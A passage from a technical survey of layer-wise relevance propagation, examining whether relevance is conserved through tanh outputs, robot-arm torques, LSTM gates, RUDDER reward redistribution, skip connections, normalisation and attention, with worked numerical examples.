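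Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for robots, commonly passes the command through a tanh function to keep it between −1 and 1. The tanh has one input and one output, so a conserving rule assigns all of the output's relevance to the input. For a raw command of 3, the squashed command is tanh(3) = 0.995, and the raw command receives a relevance of 0.995. Gradient times input gives only 3 × (1 − 0.995²) ≈ 0.03, because the curve is almost flat there. The equivalence between LRP-0 and gradient times input, which holds in ReLU networks, therefore does not hold at the tanh.

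Starting the propagation before or after the tanh only rescales the map, since the relevance is split in the same proportions either way. The total is the command the motor receives if propagation starts after the tanh, and the raw command if it starts before. The raw command shows how far it is beyond the motor's limit, which the tanh hides by mapping both 3 and 30 to almost exactly 1.

### Negative torques and joint angles

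In *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, Kim and Choi (2023) applied relevance propagation to networks that control robot arms from a camera image and joint measurements. They found that the z⁺ rule breaks in two places because torques and joint angles are centred on zero.

At the output, z⁺ treats a negative torque like a negative Q-value and gives its relevance to the neurons that pushed against it. When an arm has several joints, negative relevance from one torque also cancels positive relevance from another in the last hidden layer. Kim and Choi call this relevance degradation. They flip the signs of the weights that lead to a negative torque, so that its relevance becomes positive. With cᵢⱼ for the contribution of neuron i to torque τⱼ, their first equation amounts to

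Rᵢ = Σⱼ |τⱼ| · (share of neuron i in the contributions with the same sign as τⱼ).

In an example with two hidden neurons and two joints, the first neuron contributes 2 to the first joint's torque and 5 to the second's. The second neuron contributes −6 and −2, so the torques are −4 and 3.

| Rule at the output | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 7 | −8 | −1 |
| z⁺ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
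| Sign flip | 3 | 4 | 7 |

LRP-0 and z⁺ conserve the sum of the torques, −1, which is a poor summary of two joints working in opposite directions. The sign flip conserves the sum of their magnitudes, 4 + 3 = 7. It correctly credits the second neuron with the negative torque, but the map no longer shows which way an input pushed a joint. The equation also bases the sign on the contributions alone, without the bias. If the contributions sum to 1 and a bias of −3 makes the torque −2, the relevance is still negative.

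The second problem is at the input. Kim and Choi write z⁺ as xᵢ · max(wᵢⱼ, 0), which assumes that the inputs are positive. A joint angle of −0.5 with a weight of −4 contributes 2 to a neuron, but this formula gives the angle no relevance. Their second equation flips the signs of both the negative input and its weight, which leaves their product unchanged, so the angle receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. The earlier definition of z⁺ does the same because it uses whole contributions, but software that implements the rule by deleting negative weights still gives the angle no relevance.

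Kim and Choi multiply each joint's map by an importance factor before adding the maps together. The factor is proportional to how far the robot's hand moves per unit of torque at that joint. The weighted total is therefore proportional to the sum of the distances that each joint alone would move the hand, and is no longer a sum of torques. This sum of distances can exceed the distance the hand actually moves.

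### What the robot arms relied on

In Kim and Choi's simulated tasks, a two-joint arm reached for a target, and a seven-joint arm inserted a peg into a hole or opened a door. In their one real task, a Baxter robot moved a block from its right hand to its left. They compared three methods: z⁺ with the sign flips, a related rule that normalises absolute relevance, and guided backpropagation multiplied by the input.

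| Task | Relevance of the image | Relevance of the joint and hand measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, simulated | 20% | 80% |
| Peg insertion | 60% | 40% |
| Door opening | 30% | 70% |
| Reaching, Baxter | 35% | 65% |

The image had high relevance at the start of each run, and relevance shifted to the joint positions as the arm moved. When the target changed halfway, the relevance of the positions suddenly dropped, while that of the image and the velocities rose. The relevance of the positions recovered after several steps. Kim and Choi attribute this to the task, since the arm's position at the start doesn't indicate where the target is and the network has to get that information from the image.

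They also conclude that velocity controls large movements far from the target, since its relevance fell as the arm approached. A simpler explanation is that the arm slowed down. Their rule gives zero relevance to an input of zero, such as a black pixel, and the arm's velocities are close to zero near the target. Setting the velocities to a different value and measuring the torques would settle the matter. Agreement among the three methods does not, because all three multiply by the input in some form.

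It is also uncertain whether the total relevance reaches the camera pixels. The network uses a spatial softmax, which turns each feature map into the average position of its activity. This averages pixel coordinates in the same way that a categorical critic averages return levels, and neither of the two equations covers it.

### Walking robots as graphs

In *Explainability of deep reinforcement learning algorithms in robotic domains*, Taghian, Miwa and colleagues (2024) used LRP to find which parts of a simulated robot matter to its policy. An earlier thesis, *Representation Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms in Robotic Environments* (Taghian Jazi, 2022), gives the details of the method. Taghian Jazi describes each robot as a graph of connected parts, such as the torso, thighs and feet, and trains a graph network with soft actor-critic. Each part has its own measurements,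 and the network's layers combine them with those of neighbouring parts.

The two main robots were HalfCheetah, a runner, and Walker2D, a two-legged walker, each with six motors. The starting score was the average command for one motor, with the other commands set to zero. Taghian Jazi repeated this for every motor at every time step, averaged the relevance over 20 episodes and ten training runs, and rescaled the scores for each motor. The graph layers need not break conservation, since they combine neighbours by a sum, an average or a maximum. Taghian Jazi states in the thesis that dividing by the full weighted sum guarantees conservation, but that sum includes the bias.

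To test the scores, Taghian Jazi hid the measurements of one part at a time and trained a new agent without them. For HalfCheetah, the torso and the back thigh had the highest relevance, and hiding either caused the largest drops in performance. For Walker2D, the torso had by far the highest relevance, and without its measurements the agent learned nothing. But HalfCheetah's front foot scored higher than its effect on performance justified, and Walker2D's left leg scored lower.

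A second test blocked one motor at a time, again with new training. Walker2D's two feet had the highest scores, and blocking them hurt performance, consistent with those scores. The left thigh also had a high score, but the robot did better than normal with that motor blocked. Taghian Jazi concludes that LRP can fail for joints that behave unexpectedly or that the robot doesn't need.

Conservation suggests another reason to distrust the motor scores. A motor's score is its average relevance over all parts of the robot. If those relevances add up to the motor's command, the score is the command divided by the number of parts. Averaged over many time steps, a motor that pushes equally hard in both directions would score about zero. Dividing by the motor's largest relevance, as the thesis describes for a third robot, removes the size of the command, but the result measures how evenly the relevance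 is spread across the parts, not how much the robot needs the motor. For example, a motor with relevances of 4, 1 and 1 gets an average of 0.5 after this rescaling, and one with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 gets 1.

The scores for the measurements don't have this problem, because they compare parts of the same total, but they can still depend on the units. Taghian Jazi added the torso's horizontal position to Walker2D's measurements, which keeps growing as the robot walks. Under a rule that multiplies inputs by weights, a large position can give the torso high relevance even if that input's weight is small.

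Both tests also used newly trained agents, with ordinary fully connected networks instead of graph networks. They measured whether a robot can learn to walk without a sensor or motor, which is useful for judging how severe a fault is. The original policy may depend on a sensor that a newly trained one could do without, so a more direct test would hide the sensor from the original policy and record how its commands change.

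## Can relevance be conserved through a recurrent memory?

A recurrent memory can conserve relevance, except for what biases and stabilizers absorb, if the propagation runs back to the first observation. But the memory multiplies signals by gates, and the best-tested rule for these products assigns no relevance to the gates, even when a gate determines what the agent does.

### Why agents carry memory

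Suppose the falling-ball game shows the ball only in the first frame. No later frame reveals where the ball will land, so the agent has to remember it. Stacking the last four frames, as the Atari network does, bridges only a short gap. A recurrent network instead carries a state from each step to the next. The best-known type, the long short-term memory (LSTM), updates its state as follows:

sₜ = tanh(weighted sum of the observation and hₜ₋₁)
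cₜ = iₜsₜ + fₜcₜ₋₁
hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

Here sₜ is the signal, which carries new information, and cₜ is the content of the memory cell. Each of the three gates is a sigmoid of its own weighted sum of the observation and hₜ₋₁, so its value lies between 0 and 1. The input gate iₜ controls how much of the signal enters the cell, the forget gate fₜ controls how much of the old content stays, and the output gate oₜ controls how much of the content the rest of the network receives.

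Only the products need a new rule. The weighted sums and the addition in the second line can use the earlier rules, and a tanh passes on all of its relevance, as it did for motor commands.

### A product has no natural shares

In a sum such as 6 + 3 = 9, each term's share of the total is the term itself, but a product can't be divided this way. If a gate of 0.9 multiplies a signal of −0.8, the result is −0.72, and setting either factor to zero removes all of it. Each factor is responsible for the whole product, so gradient times input credits the full amount to both, which is why it doubled the total for the quantile embedding in IQN.

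Arras and colleagues compare four rules that avoid the double counting. If the product has a relevance of −0.72, they divide it as follows:

| Rule | Gate (0.9) | Signal (−0.8) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Proportional to the values | −6.48 | 5.76 | −0.72 |
| Proportional to the absolute values | −0.38 | −0.34 | −0.72 |
| Equal | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.72 |

All four rules conserve the total relevance. The proportional rule divides by the sum of the two factors, which is only 0.1 in this example and would be zero if the signal were −0.9, so the rule would fail. Arras and colleagues had to add 0.2 to the magnitude of the denominator to keep this rule stable on a language task, although 0.001 was enough elsewhere. In the example, adding 0.2 would absorb two thirds of the relevance.

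The signal-take-all rule treats the gate as a fixed weight. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves that the rule equals gradient times input when the software holds the gate constant during the backward pass, which makes it easy to program. The rule's defenders argue that a gate only regulates the flow of information and is not information itself. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023), a medical-imaging study of a network with gated attention, rejects this argument for its own network because the gate and the signal both shape the result. It instead splits relevance between them according to their absolute values.

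### The derivation from a Taylor expansion

Arras and colleagues also derive the signal-take-all rule from deep Taylor decomposition. Let u be the gate's weighted sum and v the signal's. They assume that the relevance of the product behaves like

R(u, v) = C · sigmoid(u) · tanh(v),

with C constant near the actual input. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so every root of R has v = 0. The gate's term in the expansion contains the factor tanh(0) = 0, so the gate receives nothing. The critique by Sixt and Landgraf, that one can choose roots to get almost any result, has less force here because every root gives the gate the same share.

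The signal's term is C · sigmoid(u) · v, which is too large because the tanh flattens out. For v = 2, tanh(v) is 0.96, so the term is about twice the relevance available. The rule still gives everything to the signal, but it passes on the relevance available instead of this term. The two would be equal if the signal used a ReLU or no activation function.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) uses a different expansion to support a different rule, the proportional rule. It expands a product x₁x₂ of two positive factors around the point (a, a), which gives the terms a(x₁ − a) and a(x₂ − a). As a approaches zero, the ratio of these terms approaches x₁ : x₂, as the proportional rule requires, but the terms also approach zero. With factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and a = 0.01, they sum to 0.013, about 3% of the product. The expansion therefore gives the ratio but accounts for almost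 none of the value that the rule divides.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues tested which rule assigns relevance correctly by using two arithmetic tasks for which the correct relevance is known. An LSTM with a single memory cell and 17 trainable parameters read a sequence of numbers, two of which were marked by their position in the input vector. It had to add the two marked numbers or subtract the second from the first. A correct explanation gives all the relevance to those two numbers, in proportion to their values, with a minus sign for the number subtracted. The results are averages over 50 trained networks for each task, tested on 2,500 sequences.

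On addition, the signal-take-all rule put 99.95% of the relevance on the two numbers, compared with 54% for the equal split and 18% for the proportional rule. Subtraction is harder because the network has to remember which number came first:

| Method (subtraction) | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
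| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Setting each input to zero | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Equal split | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| Proportional to the values | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |
| Proportional to the absolute values | 0.012 | −0.230 | 15.1% |

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, add a measure closer to conservation, the squared difference between the output and the summed relevance of the two numbers. On subtraction, it averaged 0.0008 for the signal-take-all rule and 0.04 to 0.05 for the other three LRP rules. Since the numbers lay between 0.5 and 1, an explanation that gave both zero relevance would also score about 0.04. The other rules may have sent the relevance through the gates to the unmarked numbers and the biases rather than losing it.

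Gradient times input does well here because the network has learned a nearly linear function. For a linear function without a constant term, inputs times gradients sum to the output whatever happens inside the network. This doesn't carry over to agents, whose Q-values are rarely close to linear in the inputs.

The same paper tested the rules on a network that rates film reviews by removing up to three words per sentence, most relevant first, from sentences the network had rated correctly. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and removal guided by deleting each word in turn scores 100, the signal-take-all rule scored 97, gradient times input 66, the proportional rule 15 and the equal split −3. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also gave gates no relevance, and cites an earlier suggestion that LRP works poorly on LSTMs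 when the gates are included.

These results favour the signal-take-all rule for standard LSTMs, but on the arithmetic task the rule did worse when the network had more memory cells. Arras and colleagues suspect that larger networks also store the numbers in their gates, to which the rule assigns no relevance. An agent's memory typically has dozens or hundreds of cells.

### Dividing today's score among past observations

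A recurrent network becomes an ordinary layered network when it is unrolled into one copy per time step. The starting score is the current Q-value, and the inputs are all observations since the episode began. Conservation then means that the relevance of all these observations sums to the current Q-value. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) adds up the relevance of groups of inputs, as one can for regions of an image. For an agent, the group could be all the frames in which the ball was visible.

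To see where the relevance goes, suppose the Q-value is 15 times the content of one memory cell whose forget gate is always 0.5. For simplicity, the example leaves out the output gate and the last tanh. The first frame shows the ball and adds 0.8 to the cell, the second adds nothing, and the third shows the paddle and adds 0.4.

| Frame | Added to the cell | Left at the third step | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
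| First (ball) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third (paddle) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Total | | 0.6 | 9 |

The Q-value is 15 × 0.6 = 9, and the total relevance is also 9. The forget gate reduces the first frame's relevance and its effect on the Q-value equally, so relevance is still conserved. The reduction compounds over time. With a forget gate of 0.9, only about 0.5% of an observation's contribution is left after 50 steps.

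If a researcher runs LRP on the third frame alone, the relevance map sums to 6. The other 3 points of the Q-value stay in the memory state carried over from the second step. If the third frame had been blank, the Q-value would have been 3 and the map would have been empty. A single-frame map like this has a conservation gap even if no rule lost any relevance, so the relevance of the carried-over state belongs in the report as a separate item.

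This can easily happen by accident. Training programs often cut the backward pass after a fixed number of steps to save computation; Arjona-Medina and colleagues cut it every 128 steps in their Atari experiments. An LRP program that reuses such code would stop at the same places. The Atari studies by Lapuschkin, Huber and their co-workers did not have this problem because their networks had no recurrent memory. Beylier and colleagues also define their relevance scores for feedforward policies.

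### Changing the cell to suit the explanation

Instead of searching for a better rule, one can build a memory that is easier to explain. Arras and colleagues propose several changes:

- The forget gate is fixed at 1, so old observations don't fade.
- The signal is always positive, so contributions in the cell cannot cancel.
- The signal depends only on the current observation, and the gates depend only on the outputs of memory cells at the previous step.
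- The output gate is removed, so that it cannot hide a contribution and reveal it later.

If the cell starts empty, its final content is the sum of all the products iₜsₜ. With the gates treated as weights, the relevance of the signal at step t is

R(sₜ) = iₜsₜ / (i₁s₁ + … + i_T s_T) · R(c_T),

where T is the last step. The fractions are positive and sum to one, so the cell conserves relevance exactly. The observations may still receive less. The positive signal is a sigmoid scaled by 2 to 4, with a negative bias to stop the cell from filling up. With a scale of 3 and a bias of −3, an empty observation still produces a signal of 0.14, and the relevance of that signal stays in the bias.

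The simplest version has no gates, so it has no products whose relevance must be divided between factors. Arras and colleagues expect the simplified cells to solve many of the same problems, though perhaps with more cells.

### When rewards must add up

A small conservation gap does little harm in most heatmaps. It matters much more in RUDDER, a method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues for games where the reward comes long after the actions that produced it. An LSTM processes a finished episode and predicts its return. An attribution method then divides the prediction among the time steps, and the agent trains on these shares as if they were immediate rewards.

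The new rewards must sum to the original return, or the agent may learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose one plan earns 10 points and another earns 8. If the new rewards sum to 7 for the first plan and 8 for the second, the agent will learn to prefer the worse plan. If the new rewards sum to the true return in every episode, every policy keeps its expected return, so the best policies remain the best. This argument requires undiscounted rewards, since moving a discounted reward to an earlier step would change its value, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues set the discount factor to 1.

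*RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards* considers LRP, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input) and differences between consecutive predictions as attribution methods, and prefers the last. If the LSTM predicts a final return of 2 after the first step, 8 after the second and 9 after the third, the rewards are 2, 6 and 1. The rewards always sum to the last prediction, whatever layers the network contains. LRP and integrated gradients also use later events to decide an earlier step's share, which makes the rewards noisier.

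None of the three methods guarantees the true return, because the prediction may be wrong or the reward partly random. If the true return is 10, one point is missing. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe three remedies:

| Remedy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | After the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every share by 10/9 | 2.22 | 6.67 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Pay the difference as an extra reward | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
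| Spread the difference evenly | 2.33 | 6.33 | 1.33 | 0 |

Multiplying is risky when the prediction is near zero, for the same reason that small denominators are risky in LRP. The other two remedies would also make up for any relevance that LRP lost in biases. The conserved total that RUDDER needs therefore does not have to come from the attribution method itself.

A correct total also doesn't guarantee fast learning. If the last state reveals the whole return, for instance because it includes the score, the LSTM can predict the return without using earlier states. The last step then gets all the reward, which comes as late as before. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the LSTM the differences between consecutive states. Picking up a key then appears only at the step where it happens, so the network has to remember it.

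Adding RUDDER to the PPO algorithm raised the final score in 29 of 52 Atari games and lowered it in 23. In Bowling, where the reward comes late, the score rose from 56 to 192. In Hero it fell from 32,383 to 15,068, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute to spurious redistributed rewards. These experiments used differences of predictions, so they are not evidence for LRP.

Later methods also divide up a fixed total. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) passes reward back through a graph of events, and the shares each event passes on sum to what it received, as in LRP. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), the shares sum to the outcome minus a baseline outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) traces several methods for training language models to RUDDER, including one that redistributes reward among individual tokens. But dividing up the return is not always the fastest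 approach. In *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026), RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes to learn the right decisions on a watch-repair task, while a method that identifies the decisive steps with a statistical test and estimates their values directly needed 1,532.

### The moneybag that gets no relevance

Arras and colleagues applied LRP to reward redistribution in a small game where the agent moves left or right along a line. Coins count only if the agent collects them after picking up a moneybag, and it receives the whole reward at the end. The researchers trained one of their simplified LSTMs to predict the return and compared LRP's rules for products on example episodes.

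The signal-take-all rule gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The network had learned to count coins through the signal and to open the input gate once the agent had the moneybag. The proportional rule and the equal split both gave relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it.

An idealised version with three coins shows the difference. After the moneybag, the gate is 1 and each coin sends a signal of 1, so the return is 3. The signal-take-all rule assigns 1 to each coin and 0 to the moneybag. The equal split assigns 0.5 to each coin and, if all the gates' relevance reaches the moneybag, 1.5 to the moneybag. The relevance sums to 3 under both rules, but removing one coin would lower the return by 1, and removing the moneybag would lower it by 3.

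The rules that highlighted the moneybag did not fully conserve the total relevance. A little relevance stayed in the memory cell, mainly through the input gate of the first time step. That gate depends only on earlier cell outputs, and there are none at the first step, so its relevance can only go to the bias. Arras and colleagues did not train an agent on the redistributed rewards, so the experiment does not show which rule leads to better learning.

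The signal-take-all rule gives gates no relevance, which is a serious problem for explaining agents. Many decisions depend on a condition, such as whether the agent has a key or whether a light is red, and a gate is a natural place for a network to store one. A closed gate is even harder to detect. If a red light sets a gate to 0, the product of the gate and the signal is also 0 and has no relevance to pass on, so neither the light nor the blocked signal receives relevance through that product under any of the four rules.

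The failure on the moneybag and the success on subtraction come from different networks, and a trained agent's heatmap doesn't show which case applies. One check is to run LRP twice, once with the signal-take-all rule and once with the equal split, and look for observations that gain relevance only under the equal split. Replaying the episode without such an observation would show whether the agent's action depends on it.

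## What do skip connections, normalisation and attention do to the total?

Skip connections preserve total relevance because they only add numbers. Layer normalisation and attention break conservation under gradient times input, but both conserve relevance, apart from what biases absorb, if one treats part of their calculation as constant.

### Which agents have these parts

A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. Normalisation rescales activations to a standard size, which helps large networks train stably. Attention takes a list of vectors called tokens, such as image patches or past observations, and averages them using weights that depend on their content.

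The plain Atari network has none of these parts, but many later agents have at least one. IMPALA, a method for training on many machines, introduced a deeper image encoder with skip connections that other agents have since reused. SimBa and CrossQ, two methods for controlling simulated robots, normalise activations in the critic. GTrXL uses a transformer, a network built around attention, as the agent's memory. Decision Transformer predicts the next action from a sequence of desired returns, states and past actions. Vision-language-action policies such as OpenVLA use a large language model to turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot commands.

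| Network | Skip connections | Normalisation | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA encoder | yes | none | no |
| SimBa critic | yes | layer | no |
| CrossQ critic | no | batch | no |
| GTrXL | replaced by gates | layer | yes |
| Decision Transformer | yes | layer | yes |
| OpenVLA | yes | layer and root-mean-square | yes |

### Skip connections

With a skip connection, a neuron's activation is the sum of its earlier value and the block's correction. Suppose the earlier value is 10, the correction is −9.5 and the neuron's relevance is 1. The activation is 0.5, so LRP-0 sends 10/0.5 = 20 through the skip connection and −9.5/0.5 = −19 into the block. The shares sum to 1, but each is about twenty times the neuron's relevance in magnitude.

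These large shares are correct. Under LRP-0 in a ReLU network, relevance equals activation times derivative, so a relevance of 1 at an activation of 0.5 means a derivative of 2. Without the correction, the activation would be 10 instead of 0.5, and the output would rise by 19 if the derivative stayed the same.

They make the total sensitive to small losses. If biases further down absorb 5% of the 20 points, the map's total changes by 1, which is as much relevance as the neuron started with.

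The IMPALA encoder combines skip connections with convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, which passes on the largest activation in each small patch. Doubling all inputs and biases still doubles the network's output. Under LRP-0, the gap for an IMPALA-style Q-network therefore also equals the sum of each bias times its derivative, as long as the layers after the encoder are plain.

### Splitting by absolute size

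Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, propose a different division for ResNet, a family of image classifiers with skip connections. Their ratio-based rule divides relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the two terms. In the example, the rules give:

| Rule | Skip connection (10) | Block (−9.5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
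| LRP-0 | 20 | −19 | 1 |
| Ratio-based | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| z⁺ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ratio-based rule prevents large shares but ignores signs. The block reduced the activation from 10 to 0.5, yet it receives almost half of the positive relevance. Bach and colleagues used this method of splitting relevance by absolute size as their example of a rule that conserves relevance but is misleading.

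Otsuki and colleagues tested the method on ResNet50 with 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. One test adds pixels to a blank image, most relevant first, and averages the probability of the correct class as they are added. A second test removes pixels in the same order. The score is the first average minus the second, so a good relevance map scores high.

| Method | Score on ImageNet |
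|---|---|
| Ratio-based split at all skip connections | 0.545 |
| Equal split at all skip connections | 0.517 |
| Nothing through skip connections that leave their input unchanged | 0.510 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.371 |
| Ordinary LRP | 0.011 |

On photographs of 200 bird species, the ratio-based method scored 0.582 and the best competitor 0.457.

The splitting rule explains little of the method's advantage over ordinary LRP. The method also rounds the map to eight levels, because the raw map concentrated too much relevance in irrelevant places. In a variant that apparently sent no relevance through the unchanged skip connections, removing the rounding lowered the score from 0.510 to 0.376. That is still far above the LRP baseline's 0.011, so some other difference between the methods must account for most of the gap. Replacing z⁺ with LRP-ε in the later blocks raised the full method's score from 0.545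 to 0.644, a larger gain than any choice of split produced.

Otsuki and colleagues also measured conservation on 100 images. The summed relevance matched the predicted class probability at the input and at two points inside the network. This applies to the relevance before rounding, since rounding can change the sum. Because probabilities are never negative, the test does not cover the problems z⁺ has with negative Q-values.

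On 311 of the 1,000 images, the method did no better than Grad-CAM's average score. Among the 100 worst cases, the map most often covered too small an area (40 cases) or marked the wrong pixels (35).

For an agent, LRP-0 is a reasonable default at the skip-connection additions because it keeps the sign of each block's correction. The ratio-based rule may show more clearly which inputs the network uses, but its relevance scores don't show whether an input raised or lowered the Q-value.

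### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts an average μ from a neuron's activation x, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale s and shift t. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of examples. When the agent acts, the network normally uses stored values, and the whole step becomes a multiplication plus a constant:

y = (s/σ)·x + (t − sμ/σ).

In the normalisation formula s(x − μ)/σ + t, the constant t − sμ/σ acts as a bias. With x = 3, μ = 2, σ = 0.5, s = 1 and t = 0, the output is 6 − 4 = 2. If the output's relevance is also 2, LRP-0 gives 6 to the activation and −4 to the constant. A network can therefore have a conservation gap even if none of its convolutions has a bias.

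Otsuki and colleagues instead pass relevance through batch normalisation unchanged, so the activation gets all 2 points and the total stays the same. This can assign relevance to the wrong contribution when the learned scale is negative. Suppose two contributions of 3 and −1 add up to x = 2, and the normalisation computes y = −x + 3 = 1. The first contribution lowers y and the second raises it. Passing the relevance to x and then applying z⁺ assigns all of it to the first. Merging the normalisation into the weights beforehand turns the contributions into −3 and 1, and z⁺ then correctly assigns all the relevance to the second.

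LRP software also has to run the network with the stored normalisation statistics. If it uses batch statistics instead, the Q-value of one state depends on the other states in the batch, and some of the relevance belongs to those states.

### Why layer normalisation removes the total

Layer normalisation uses the mean m and variance v of the activations in the current example, even when the agent acts:

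yᵢ = (xᵢ − m) / √(v + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If we ignore it, multiplying every xᵢ by the same positive number leaves every yᵢ unchanged, because the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation are multiplied by that number too. By Euler's theorem, if we multiply each xᵢ by the derivative of the output with respect to it, the products sum to zero, whatever the output is.

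Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, give the exact amount that gradient times input keeps:

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − v/(ε + v)) · Σᵢ R(yᵢ).

With a variance of 1 and the common setting ε = 0.00001, only 0.001% of the total gets through.

One remedy for normalisation is to treat the standard deviation as a constant while propagating relevance. The layer then subtracts the mean and divides by a constant, which is a weighted sum without a bias, so LRP-0 conserves the total.

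For example, activations of 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the normalised values are 1 and −1. With output weights of 2 and 1, the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. If the standard deviation stays fixed at 1, the output equals 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The relevance is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for the first activation and −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 for the second, which sum to the output of 1.

Layer normalisation turns any two unequal activations into 1 and −1, so small changes to either don't affect the output, and gradient times input gives both zero. In a layer with more activations, gradient times input usually gives some nonzero values, but they still sum to zero. For example, activations of 3, 3, 1 and 1 again have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and output weights of 2, 0, 1 and 0 again give an output of 1.

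| | First (3) | Second (3) | Third (1) | Fourth (1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | −3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation fixed | 3.75 | −2.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1 |
| Relevance passed straight through | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in output if set to zero | 3.52 | −1.98 | 0.42 | −0.35 | 1.61 |

The second activation has an output weight of zero, but it raises the mean, which lowers the first normalised value. Holding only the standard deviation constant keeps this effect. Passing each normalised value's relevance to its own activation also conserves the total, but it ignores the mean and gives the third activation the wrong sign in this example.

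Some networks normalise activations without subtracting the mean. Root-mean-square normalisation, which many language models use, only divides by the activations' typical size. SimbaV2, the successor to SimBa, rescales its activations to a fixed length. Gradient times input sums to zero for these layers too, but holding the divisor fixed leaves each activation's relevance unchanged.

### When one normalisation layer goes unnoticed

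A single normalisation layer without the special rule can leave the total far from the output score, and the resulting map may still look normal. *HiLRP* tested AttnLRP on five image classifiers with layers that AttnLRP has no rules for, so the software falls back on plain gradients. The table compares the total as a fraction of the class score with how often the most relevant pixel lay on the object, over 100 images.

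| Classifier | Total, AttnLRP | Hits, AttnLRP | Total, HiLRP | Hits, HiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 80% | 0.38 | 98% |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.13 | 96% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 93% | 0.35 | 97% |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 89% | 0.16 | 96% |

The total relevance vanished in four of the classifiers, but the most relevant pixel still lay on the object at least 80% of the time, so checking that pixel's location would not have revealed the error.

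Skip connections help explain how the same fault can also inflate the total. In the earlier example, 20 points went through the skip connection and −19 into the block. If the block begins with a layer normalisation that has no special rule, the relevance below that layer sums to zero instead of −19. The 20 points on the skip connection remain, so the total rises from 1 to 20. The paper does not say whether this caused the threefold inflation in Swin-B.

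*HiLRP*'s totals are also well below 1 at the pixel level. The paper reports exact conservation at the token level and attributes the remaining gap to the gamma rule in the first layers, which turn pixels into tokens. Its software stops with an error if any normalisation layer runs without its LRP rule. A similar check would be useful in LRP code for agents.

### Attention and its covariance

In an attention layer, each output yⱼ is a weighted average of the tokens xᵢ:

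yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ.

The weights pᵢⱼ come from a softmax over matching scores qᵢⱼ. Each score is the product of a query, computed from the token x′ⱼ that receives information, and a key, computed from the token xᵢ that may supply it. Tokens therefore affect the output through both their content and the weights.

Gradient times input counts both effects. Ali and colleagues derive the resulting total:

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) + Σⱼ R(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x)ᵀ ∂f/∂yⱼ.

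The last term contains the covariance between matching scores and token contents under the attention weights. It is zero only if the tokens with high scores do not shift the output in any particular direction. A useful attention layer selects tokens by their contents, so the term will rarely be zero. The same kind of covariance replaced the Q-value entirely in the categorical critic, but here it is added to the correct total.

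Suppose an agent's attention reads two past frames to compute a value. The frames have contents of 10 and 2, and their matching scores are 1.10 and 0. The attention weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 7.5 + 0.5 = 8. The covariance of content and score under these weights is 1.65, so gradient times input gives a total of 8 + 2 × 1.65 = 11.30.

### Two rules for attention

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, which is also the rule for gates in recurrent networks. The layer becomes an ordinary weighted sum, and the two frames receive 7.5 and 0.5, which sum to 8.

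Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also want to explain why the network attended to a token. They divide the relevance of each product pᵢⱼxᵢ equally between the weight and the content. The weights' share then goes back through the softmax by the rule

Rᵢ = qᵢ (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ Σₖ R(pₖ)).

In the example, the weights' shares are 3.75 and 0.25. The first matching score receives 1.10 × (3.75 − 0.75 × 4) = 0.82, and the second receives nothing because its score is zero.

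| Rule | Contents of the frames | Matching scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 7.5 and 0.5 | 3.30 | 11.30 |
| Attention weights fixed | 7.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 8 |
| AttnLRP | 3.75 and 0.25 | 0.82 | 4.82 |

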